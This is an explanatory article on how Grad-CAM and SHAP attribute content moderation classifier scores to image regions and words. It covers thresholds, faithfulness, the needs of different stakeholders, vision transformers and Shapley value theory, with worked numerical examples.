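# Grad-CAM and SHAP as explanations of content moderation decisions

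## What does it mean to explain a moderation decision?

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on an online platform. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could review, so they use classifiers, machine learning models that score posts for categories such as "hate speech" or "nudity". TikTok removed about 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, and automated systems took down about 153 million of them, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The company restored 8.4 million videos after reviewing them further.

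A classifier outputs a score without a reason. Researchers have therefore developed post-hoc explanations, computed after the decision without changing the model. Two of the best known methods are Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which marks the regions of an image tied to the score, and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides the score among the parts of an input, such as the words of a comment. Both produce attributions, which are numbers giving each part's share in the score. Software usually displays them as a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image or text.

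### From upload to removal

Two posts can serve as examples. The first is an imaginary photograph of a street march with a hate group's emblem on a banner. The second is a real, sarcastic comment from a news site, which says Hillary Clinton "sure enjoys looking down on us poor, deplorable masses". The text classifier that Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained in *Beyond Accuracy* wrongly flagged this comment as toxic.

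The platform sends each uploaded post to a model for its medium. For each category, the model outputs a logit z, which can be any number, and the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a probability. A logit of 0 gives 0.50, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 4 gives 0.98. The platform then compares the probability with its thresholds. Suppose it removes everything above 0.95 and sends anything between 0.60 and 0.95 to a moderator. It would then remove the photograph immediately if its logit were 4, and send the comment to a moderator if its logit were 2.

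Those numbers are invented, but platforms do work this way. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) similarly says that platforms immediately remove posts flagged with high confidence, while trained reviewers handle the remaining flags, user reports and appeals. At Meta, though, some user reports never reach a person, because the technology acts on a report by itself when it can analyse the post.

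An explanation of the score is therefore only part of an explanation of the decision. At a removal threshold of 0.85, the comment would have been removed without anyone reading it, and no attribution would show that, because the threshold is not part of the model. Staff choose it by weighing wrongful removals against missed violations. Dhara and Sheth's results illustrate this trade-off. Their classifier labelled 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would have reached 92%. Of the 314 comments the classifier flagged, 118 were harmless.

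### What the classifier computes

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixel values. *Advancing Content Moderation* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes the convolutional neural network as the established tool for finding nudity or violence in such grids. The network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a high value wherever the patch beneath it resembles a pattern the filter has learned. The grid of these values is called a feature map. Later layers slide new filters over the earlier maps, so the patterns they detect progress from edges and patches of colour to faces, bare skin or emblems. The maps also become coarser. ResNet-50, a common design, turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,048 maps of only 7 by 7 cells. Each cell still corresponds to a region of the photograph, which Grad-CAM relies on. The last layer combines the maps into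 one logit per category.

Grad-CAM also needs gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the logit changes when one number inside the network changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising a cell of a feature map by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.03, the gradient for that cell is 3.

For text, software first cuts the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, then updates these lists layer by layer, mixing into each token's list some information from the other tokens. After a dozen layers, the numbers for "masses" also reflect "deplorable" and the mocking "Lady" at the start of the sentence. Dhara and Sheth used RoBERTa, a relative of the language model BERT. *xList-Hate* (2026) calls models of this family the "standard backbone" of supervised hate speech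 classification. RoBERTa adds a special classification token to every text, and a final layer computes the score from that token's numbers alone. Those numbers already combine information from many words, so nobody can read a single word's contribution directly off the network. SHAP estimates it from outside the network by masking, which means removing or replacing words in many combinations and recording how the score changes.

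### Three meanings of "why was this removed?"

Someone who asks why a post was removed may want to know which parts of it affected the model's score, how the model came to behave that way, or which rule the post broke. Each question requires evidence from a different source.

The model behaves as it does because of how it was trained. People label thousands of posts under a policy, and the training procedure adjusts the model until its scores separate the posts labelled as violations from the rest. A traditional classifier is never given the policy text, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so it has to infer the policy from the labels. If the labellers happened to mark most comments containing a certain political insult as toxic, the insult will raise the score whether or not any rule forbids it.

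*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) measured how much a classifier's performance depends on its training posts. The study trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on one hate speech dataset at a time and scored it by macro-F1, which gives the hateful and harmless classes equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored between .80 and .82 on new posts from the same dataset. A version trained on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter scored only .27 on HateCheck, a set of sentences written to test hate speech detectors. Because the datasets differ in their definitions, sources and annotators, the drop cannot be attributed to any one of these. To find the cause of a particular error, an investigator would need the training posts and the labellers' instructions.

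The question of which rule a post broke is closer to law than to statistics. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) formalise it in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. Given rules numbered 1 to m, the outcome y is 0 if the post breaks none of them and j if it breaks rule j. Detecting a violation means determining whether y differs from 0, while selecting the policy means finding j. One of their benchmarks divides Facebook's hate speech policy into 41 labels. A classifier with a single "toxic" output cannot identify j. One with 41 outputs would at least identify a rule, but a high score for "dehumanising speech" still does not establish that the post meets the rule's conditions or falls outside its exceptions, such as the one for people who quote abuse to condemn it.

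Grad-CAM and SHAP show only which parts of a post moved the model's score. Each takes a finished model, one post and one chosen output, and assigns numbers to pieces of that post. The calculation does not use the history of the labels or the wording of the rules. Calabrese and colleagues use the example post "immigrants are parasites". The kind of explanation they favour tags "immigrants" as the target and protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. SHAP might well give high values to the same words, but the reader would have to supply the tags that connect them to the rule.

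Splitting a rule into separate questions for a model only partly explains a decision. Paschalides and colleagues tried this with models that choose among fixed answers. All the models identified the group mentioned in a text with a macro-F1 above .92, but none exceeded .54 on the type of hateful conduct, and the researchers warn against treating such answers as verified reasons for sanctions. Large language models can also write a rationale that cites a rule, but the rationale may not match the computation that produced the decision.

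### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be wrong about what the model used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's actual decision process. The paper treats faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used), plausibility (how convincing it looks to a person) and utility (whether it helps people do what they set out to do) as separate dimensions of quality.

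The comment about Clinton probably shows faithfulness without plausibility. Dhara and Sheth found that in false positives like this one, SHAP placed the weight on isolated trigger words. No sensible reader would accept a single word as grounds for calling that sentence toxic. But if the score did depend on such words, the explanation is accurate and the fault lies in the classifier. Whether it did is uncertain, because they inspected cases by eye and did not measure faithfulness.

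The reverse can happen in the march example. Suppose nearly all the hate-group photographs in the training set came from one website that stamps a watermark in the corner, and the classifier has come to rely on that watermark. An explanation tool highlights the emblem on the banner, and everyone who sees the heatmap finds it convincing. But painting over the emblem hardly changes the score, while cropping out the watermark makes it drop sharply. Nobody could have discovered this from the heatmap alone, without changing the photograph and running the model again.

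### Who needs an explanation, and of what

Developers want explanations, above all, to be faithful to the model. An explanation that looks absurd is often the most useful to them, since it may show that the model relies on a watermark or a trigger word, a problem they can then correct in the training data. They also have access to the model and can run the masking tests themselves.

Moderators have seconds per post and know the policy well, so a general paragraph of policy text adds little for them. A pointer to the words that break a particular rule could save them time. Unlike most developers, they also risk overreliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is wrong. A persuasive heatmap on a harmless post could make that more likely.

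Affected users need to know which rule they allegedly broke, what in the post broke it, and how to request human review. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, called for clearer explanations of disabled accounts and for human review of hard cases, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). Infobae also cites the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which found a documented reply in only 98 of 296 cases with a reported appeal. Meta's AI assistant now offers to help people understand content decisions and track their appeals. Word scores would show users which passage mattered to the classifier, but they would also show abusers which words to misspell to avoid detection.

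Lawyers, dispute bodies, regulators and courts need an explanation they can test, one that states the rule, the facts that supposedly meet it, and whether a person or a machine decided. The EU's out-of-court dispute bodies overturned platform decisions in 52% of resolved disputes, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. EU law also requires platforms to send users a statement of reasons, and whether attributions could help fill one is a separate legal question. Regulators face a further difficulty because they look for patterns across millions of decisions, and an attribution concerns only one post.

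### Where dedicated classifiers remain

Grad-CAM and SHAP are most naturally suited to dedicated classifiers, so their practical importance depends on how much moderation still runs on such models. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderators and more on AI, including new tools built on large language models (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Language models have already replaced about half of all human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, and Meta plans to raise that share to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026.

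In Meta's tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) collects accounts from employees who described frequent wrongful removals and a poor grasp of nuance, especially outside English. Meta's figures concern work that people used to do and do not show how many of the older classifiers still run underneath the new systems.

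Other companies run a model that needs little compute before one that needs much more. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at TikTok in which a light filter compares new videos with known bad ones and drops 97.5% of the traffic. A multimodal language model, which handles images as well as text, judges the rest. It outputs "Yes" or "No", and the system converts the logits of those two tokens into a probability with an adjustable threshold, so the later steps are much the same as before. On TikTok's test videos, this model reached an F1 score of 61%, against 37% for a type of traditional classifier that the paper describes as still widely used. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI similarly uses small, fast classifiers to select what a slower reasoning model reviews.

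Price is one reason for the arrangement. *Comparative Efficiency Analysis of Lightweight Transformer Models* (2026) reports that small text classifiers need roughly 2 to 6 milliseconds per item. Paschalides and colleagues measured about 1.4 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, at $1.18 per thousand texts. At that price, a platform with 100 million comments a day would pay about $118,000 daily. Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of answers, cost 3 cents per thousand, so price is becoming a weaker reason to use older classifiers.

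Accuracy is a better reason to use a trained classifier when a platform has plenty of its own labelled posts. DistilBERT scored .80 to .82 on the three datasets that supplied its training posts, while GPT-6 Sol, which had no such training, scored .90, .78 and .68. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading model.

The market for ready-made text classifiers is nevertheless shrinking. Google's Jigsaw unit will shut down Perspective API, its toxicity-scoring service for publishers and platforms, after 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and weaker demand for a standalone tool. At least one very large platform still uses dedicated models for images. According to TikTok's account of how it handled hate speech in the second half of 2025, reported by Social Media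 Today, the platform uses computer vision models to identify the emblems and logos of hate groups, the same task that the photograph of the march would present.

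## How does Grad-CAM turn an image classifier's score into a heatmap?

Grad-CAM adds together the feature maps inside a convolutional network, weighting each by its effect on the score for one category. This way of combining feature maps came from an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), which worked only for networks of a particular design.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed CAM for networks that end very simply. After the last convolutional layer, such a network averages each feature map down to a single number, a step known as global average pooling. It then multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the logit. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k in row i and column j, N the number of cells in a map, and wₖ the weight that connects map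 k to the chosen category. The logit is

z = Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Both operations are sums, so their order makes no difference. Applying the weights first, cell by cell, gives a map:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

The logit equals the average of M's cells, plus a constant that many networks add at the end and that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. Each cell therefore holds one region's contribution to the score, and enlarging M to the size of the photograph shows where the score came from. The map depends on the category. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

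Many popular networks of the time, including AlexNet and VGG, instead passed their last feature maps through several fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every cell. No single weight then links a feature map to a category. To use CAM on these networks, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with pooling and one linear layer, then retrained the networks on 1.3 million images. Accuracy usually fell by 1 to 2 percentage points. AlexNet's error rate rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%.

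A heatmap drawn from the rebuilt network explains only that network's output, even though the removal was based on the original network's output. For a platform, this may be a bigger problem than the lost accuracy.

### The steps of Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the need to rebuild the network by using gradients in place of the learned weights. In a network of CAM's design, raising any cell of map k by a small amount changes the logit by wₖ/N times that amount, so the gradient in every cell is the learned weight divided by the constant N. In a network with more layers after the feature maps, no such weight exists, but software can still compute the gradient. The Grad-CAM procedure has six steps.

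1. Run the photograph through the network, choose a category, and keep its logit z and the feature maps Aₖ of a late convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit for every cell of every map: ∂z/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Average the gradients over each map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂z/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the weighted feature maps: S(i, j) = Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j).
5. Replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU: H(i, j) = max(0, S(i, j)).
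6. Enlarge H to the size of the photograph, rescale its values to run from 0 to 1, and display them as colours.

ResNet-50 ends in pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM applied to its last feature maps gives the same heatmap as CAM with the negative values removed. For other networks, the weights are an approximation based on treating everything after the chosen layer as linear near this photograph. Averaging the gradients also discards information about where in a map the gradient was high. A variant called HiResCAM keeps that information by multiplying each cell by its own gradient.

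Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Cai (2025) timed several methods in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With ResNet-50 on one server, Grad-CAM took 30 minutes. Score-CAM, which avoids gradients by overlaying each feature map on the photograph and running the network again, took more than 32 hours.

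### A worked example

Suppose the platform also scores the photograph of the street march for "weapon", and that the network has only two feature maps, each with 2 by 2 cells. A man on the left holds up a rifle, and a child at the lower right carries an orange water pistol. A flagpole and a plastic horn are at the upper right. Map A₁ responds to long metal shapes. Map A₂ responds to brightly coloured plastic, which lowers the "weapon" score because the training photographs of toy guns had the label "harmless".

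| Cell | A₁ (metal) | Gradient for A₁ | A₂ (plastic) | Gradient for A₂ | Weighted sum S | Heatmap H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |

The gradients for A₁ average 0.5 and those for A₂ average −0.3, so α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = −0.3. In the top left cell, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 0 = 2.0. In the bottom right, it is 0.5 × 0 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.9, which step 5 turns into 0. Dividing by the largest value, 2.0, gives 1 in the top left, 0.35 in the bottom left and 0 on the right. The software then stretches these four numbers over the photograph, and the viewer sees a bright patch over the rifle that fades towards the man's feet.

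### Layer and grid

For the layer in step 1, Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, because its maps respond to object parts while still recording their position. In VGG-16 and AlexNet, the heatmaps located the object less and less well as they used earlier layers. Early layers detect edges and textures that a cat shares with a dog or a carpet. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from the last group of layers located both the cat and the dog in a test photograph, but maps from earlier groups, which have a different resolution, did not.

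Late convolutional layers have coarse grids. The last one in VGG-16 has 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to a 16 by 16 pixel square of a 224 by 224 photograph. ResNet-50's has 7 by 7 cells, each corresponding to a 32 by 32 pixel square. If a banner carried a hate group's emblem 20 pixels wide, the emblem might occupy only part of one ResNet-50 cell. The heatmap could place it somewhere on the banner but could not trace its outline or separate it from the lettering beside it. Selvaraju and colleagues show a similar failure, in which a map missed thin bicycles, and suspect that the 14 by 14 grid was the cause. Zhou and colleagues had earlier attributed GoogLeNet's poor localisation to its 7 by 7 grid, and removed some of the network's layers to get a 14 by 14 grid.

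Step 6 usually enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each pixel by blending the nearest cells. This blending hides the individual cells and gives a Grad-CAM heatmap smooth contours, which show a level of detail that the network did not compute.

### Category and score

Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for any category, including ones the classifier rejected. For a wrongly flagged post, the useful heatmap is normally the one for the category the model chose. Cai describes a tiger shark that the network ResNet-18 classified as a hammerhead. The heatmap for "hammerhead" covered only the shark's tail, whereas for correctly classified sharks of either species it covered the body. A reader could infer from the "hammerhead" heatmap, but not from one for "tiger shark", that the tail had misled the network.

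A heatmap can also look sensible for a category the model has rejected. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly changed the pixels of a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" less than one in a quadrillion. The "tiger cat" heatmap still highlighted the cat. They count this as robustness, which is a fair description when the goal is to locate objects. In moderation, though, a "weapon" heatmap that highlights a weapon is no evidence that the "weapon" score came near the threshold.

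Grad-CAM software can take the gradient of either the logit or the probability. If the classifier converts each category's logit to a probability separately, both give the same heatmap. The gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is the same in every cell (about 0.018 at a logit of 4), so the final rescaling cancels it.

Classifiers that must pick one category from several use softmax instead, which divides e^z for each category by the sum over all categories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With softmax, the choice between logit and probability does affect the heatmap. Cai proved that, before negative values are dropped, the probability heatmap equals a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen category's logit heatmap and those of the other categories. Regions that support another category therefore lose brightness.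 In Cai's test photograph, the logit heatmap for "tiger cat" also lit up a boxer dog, and the probability heatmap did not. But when the probability was extremely close to 1, as with an axolotl where it was within 10⁻¹⁵, its gradients shrank to almost nothing and the heatmap missed the animal.

Selvaraju and colleagues use the logit, which avoids this failure. However, Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two networks could give identical probabilities for a photograph and all its near neighbours, yet produce very different heatmaps from their logits. This is possible because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. If that amount varies with the feature maps, adding it still changes the logits' gradients. Lerma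 and Lucas nonetheless favour the logit for Grad-CAM because of the vanishing gradients. They also found implementations that use the probability, so readers cannot tell from the name "Grad-CAM" alone which number the software used.

### Negative evidence and brightness

Step 5 discards negative values, which count against the category. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this step by testing how well the maps locate objects. They drew a box around the largest highlighted region in each ImageNet validation image and counted an error if the category or the box was wrong. The error rate was 59.65% with the step and 74.98% without it, because negative values tended to mark other objects.

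But locating the object is a different goal from explaining the score. In the worked example, the water pistol lowered the "weapon" score substantially, yet its cell ends up at 0, the same value an empty patch of road would get. A user appealing the removal of a photograph of toy guns would want to know whether the orange plastic affected the score at all. Cai makes the general point that some regions contribute negatively, so the map before step 5 is the fuller explanation.

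Rescaling in step 6 removes another piece of information. The usual formula, as Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) give it in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, subtracts the smallest value in the heatmap and divides by the range:

H′(i, j) = (H(i, j) − min H) / (max H − min H)

When step 5 has set at least one cell to zero, this rescaling is the same as dividing by the maximum. A second photograph might show a man with a furled umbrella and produce the same gradients, but feature maps with one tenth of their former values. The heatmap would then hold 0.2 and 0.07 before rescaling, instead of 2.0 and 0.7. After rescaling it would hold 1 and 0.35, the same values as for the first photograph. The umbrella would appear as bright as the rifle, although the evidence for a weapon is ten times weaker.

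A short companion paper by Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), also titled *Grad-CAM*, already describes normalising the map for display. Normalising does little harm when the only question is which part of one photograph mattered most, but a moderator who looks at hundreds of heatmaps in a row may well read brightness as confidence. Showing the classifier's score and the unscaled maximum next to each heatmap, or using one fixed colour scale for all of them, would guard against that.

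### Guided Grad-CAM and the counterfactual version

Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed two extensions. One, Guided Grad-CAM, addresses the coarse grid by using guided backpropagation, an older technique that traces gradients back to the pixels and passes on only the positive ones. Guided backpropagation produces sharp drawings of whiskers and edges, but its drawings for "tiger cat" and "boxer" look almost the same. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the ordinary heatmap and multiplies it by the drawing, pixel by pixel. The result shows fine detail within the highlighted region, such as the cat's stripes and pointed ears.

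In one test, 43 online workers viewed explanations for photographs that contained two kinds of object and tried to identify which kind each explanation represented. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guided Grad-CAM therefore improved their accuracy, but only to modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Its sharp detail comes from guided backpropagation, which barely depends on the category, so crisp outlines of the emblem in the march photograph would not show that the classifier had used the emblem's shape.

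The counterfactual version reverses the sign of the gradients in step 3:

αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ −∂z/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Everything else stays the same. In the worked example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.3, and the heatmap shows 0.9 in the bottom right, 0.1 in the top right and nothing on the left. The highest value marks the water pistol, which suggests that removing the toy would make the classifier more confident of a weapon, though only a test on an edited photograph could confirm that. The heatmap values are the ones that step 5 discarded, with their signs reversed, so software could display evidence for and against a weapon in two colours with almost no extra computation.

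### Grad-CAM++

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) tries to fix how Grad-CAM handles photographs with several objects of the same kind. Its example uses three feature maps of 80 cells each, which detect parts of the object in 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 wherever a map detects something and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's averages are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the largest instance dominates the heatmap and the smallest almost disappears. In a photograph of the march, one big banner could dominate the heatmap in the same way and leave two small badges with the same emblem barely visible.

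Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted one and counts only positive gradients:

αₖ = Σᵢⱼ cₖ(i, j) × max(0, ∂z/∂Aₖ(i, j))

In the illustration, coefficients of 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 give all three maps a weight of 1, so the instances appear equally bright. For real networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive the coefficients from second and third derivatives of the score.

*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) argues that this derivation does not hold up. It treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the feature maps, and its starting equation has infinitely many solutions. Lerma and Lucas also computed the coefficients for 10,000 images and found that they clustered around 1/2. Rescaling the heatmap removes a factor that is nearly the same everywhere, so the method reduces to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients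 dropped before averaging. Some software applies this simpler rule and calls the result "Grad-CAM".

In the worked example, all the gradients for A₂ are negative, so dropping negative gradients reduces its weight to 0 and the plastic no longer counts against a weapon. The top right cell, with its flagpole and horn, rises from 0 to a quarter of the maximum. Cai reports a more serious effect in a photograph of a cat and a dog. When the target was "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid that the network ranked as the least likely category, Grad-CAM++ still highlighted the animals, which gave that category no support. Its ability to find every instance of an object may be useful for drawing boxes.

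### Adapting the method to vision transformers

Vision transformers have no feature maps of the kind Grad-CAM requires. They cut a photograph into square patches and turn each patch into a token with its own list of numbers. The standard design adds a classification token, as RoBERTa does for text, and computes the score from that token alone.

The usual adaptation rearranges the tokens into a grid. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a tutorial for the widely used pytorch_grad_cam library, demonstrates this on a transformer that reads photographs of 384 by 384 pixels in patches of 32 by 32, which gives 144 patch tokens and one classification token. The code deletes the classification token and arranges the other 144 in a 12 by 12 grid. The first numbers in all the tokens' lists together form feature map 1, the second numbers form feature map 2, and so on. The formulas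 then apply as before.

Grad-CAM produces a blank heatmap when applied to the output of this transformer's last layer. The score depends only on the classification token at that point, so the gradient for every patch token is zero. Cheng (2025) adds that training gives the last layer's patch tokens no task of their own, and shows Grad-CAM missing its targets on such a model. The library's recipe for this transformer therefore uses the second-to-last layer. Even there, each token contains information from the rest of the photograph, so a bright cell in the heatmap is weaker evidence about that place than it would be in a convolutional network.

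Wall and colleagues catalogued the other decisions. Within a single layer, a programmer could use the tokens from before or after several operations, or the attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on every other. The weights could come from gradients averaged over the patches or from the classification token's gradient. For ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, these options yield well over 100 plausible heatmaps of one photograph. On a picture of a terrier, some heatmaps covered the dog, others covered its surroundings, and a few looked almost like negatives of the expected result. Anyone who saw the heatmaps before choosing a method could pick the most persuasive one.

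Researchers seldom report which version they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers from major computer vision and machine learning conferences and one open-access journal that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited work that did. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. To make heatmaps reproducible, Wall and colleagues recommend that researchers state the layer, the exact numbers they used as feature maps, the score they differentiated, how they handled the classification token and how they combined the results into a grid.

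Some researchers have instead designed methods for transformers from the start. In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2025) use the gradients of the attention maps as the explanation and combine them over all layers, so users don't have to choose a single layer. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows that the original class activation mapping works without retraining on transformers that average their patch tokens before one linear layer, because these models end in the same way as the networks Zhou and colleagues designed it for.

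## How does SHAP divide a text classifier's score among the words?

Unlike Grad-CAM, SHAP needs only the scores that a classifier gives to masked copies of a post, so it can explain a commercial model whose inner workings are secret. It uses a rule from game theory to divide the post's score among the words.

### Sharing a result among players

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, illustrates it with a story about three men who answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The group earns $1 for each question its best member answers correctly, for a total of $5.

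Each man's fair share, called his Shapley value, is the amount he adds when he joins the group, averaged over every order in which the men could join one at a time. The first man adds $5 if he joins before the second and $1 if he joins after him, which averages $3. The second adds $4 if he joins before the first and nothing otherwise, which averages $2. The third never adds anything, so his share is zero.

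Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the $5 themselves, and 30 others to divide a "sickness score" between two symptoms. Their answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with two earlier explanation methods. Shapley values therefore seem to match people's sense of fair credit, at least in small puzzles where people already know how the total is determined.

In a text classifier, the players are the words and the result is the score. Let M be the number of words, S a set of words that does not include word i, and v(S) the score when only the words in S are visible. The Shapley value of word i is

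φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all M! orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. "Order" here means the order in which the words become visible; their positions in the sentence don't change. The second bracket is the amount that word i adds to the score when it joins S. The formula therefore gives the same result as averaging what word i adds over all orders of arrival. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes both versions.

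### A three-word example

Take the clumsy comment "you not stupid" and suppose that a toxicity classifier gives these probabilities to its eight possible versions:

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| you | 0.1 |
| not | 0.1 |
| stupid | 0.6 |
| you, not | 0.1 |
| you, stupid | 0.9 |
| not, stupid | 0.2 |
| you, not, stupid | 0.3 |

Three words can appear in six orders. In the order "you", "stupid", "not", the first word leaves the score at 0.1, the second raises it to 0.9, and the third lowers it to 0.3. The contributions are therefore 0, +0.8 and −0.6. The other orders work the same way:

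| Order of appearance | you | not | stupid |
|---|---|---|---|
| you, not, stupid | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| you, stupid, not | 0 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| not, you, stupid | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| not, stupid, you | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| stupid, you, not | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| stupid, not, you | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| **Average** | **+0.083** | **−0.267** | **+0.383** |

The averages sum to 0.2, the gap between the full comment's score of 0.3 and the fully masked comment's 0.1. "You" has no effect alone but gets a positive value because it turns "stupid" into a personal insult, raising the score from 0.6 to 0.9. "Not" also has no effect alone, but it gets a large negative value because it cancels most of the insult.

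A SHAP value is an average over many situations, so it does not predict what a particular edit would do. Subtracting the value of "not" from the full score gives 0.3 + 0.267, or about 0.57, but the classifier gives "you stupid" 0.9. Finding out what deleting a word would have changed requires running the classifier again on the edited comment.

The single-word values also don't show which words work together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an extension, the Shapley-Taylor index, that also gives values to groups of words. Applied to pairs in the example, it gives "stupid" +0.5 alone and the other two words 0. The pair "you" and "stupid" gets +0.233, "not" and "stupid" −0.467, and "you" and "not" −0.067. The values still sum to 0.2, but they now show that "not" matters because of "stupid". The explanation can get long, though, because a 50-word comment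 has 1,225 pairs.

### What the uniqueness theorem establishes

Other rules could divide the 0.2 differently. Lundberg and Lee's case for Shapley values is a theorem about additive explanations, which start from a base value φ₀ (here 0.1) and add one number for each word that is present. They list three desirable properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the base value and the words' values add up to the score of the post.
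- **Missingness:** a part that is absent from the original input gets a value of 0.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a word adds at least as much as before in every combination, the word's value does not fall.

Consistency matters when a platform retrains its classifier. If "stupid" raises the score more in the new version than in the old one, regardless of which other words are present, an explanation that gave the word a lower value in the new version would mislead anyone comparing the two.

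As stated, the theorem is false, because the Shapley values are not the only additive explanation with all three properties. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a simple counterexample, a procedure that masks the words one by one in a fixed order and credits each with the drop in score it causes. Masking the three-word comment from left to right changes its score from 0.3 to 0.2, then to 0.6 and then to 0.1, which gives "you" 0.1, "not" −0.4 and "stupid" 0.5. Masking from right to left gives "stupid" 0.2 and the other two words nothing. Both procedures have all three properties, but only the first gives "not" any effect on the score.

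The missing condition is symmetry, which requires equal values for two words that always have the same effect. Lundberg and Lee (2016) included it among their assumptions in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, but dropped it in 2017 because they believed that consistency implied it. Van Batenburg restores it, tidies up the definitions, and proves the corrected theorem. The thesis also shows that the formula printed in the 2017 paper fails local accuracy, because it pairs the weights with the wrong sets. Neither error affects the method, since Shapley values satisfy symmetry and the formula above is the standard one.

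As Sarpong and Commey stress, the corrected theorem still assumes a fixed value function, the rule for computing v(S). Given the eight scores in the example, it singles out +0.083, −0.267 and +0.383 as the Shapley values. It does not determine what should replace a masked word, whether to record probabilities or logits, or whether the units should be words or tokens. Each of these choices changes the scores, and therefore the Shapley values.

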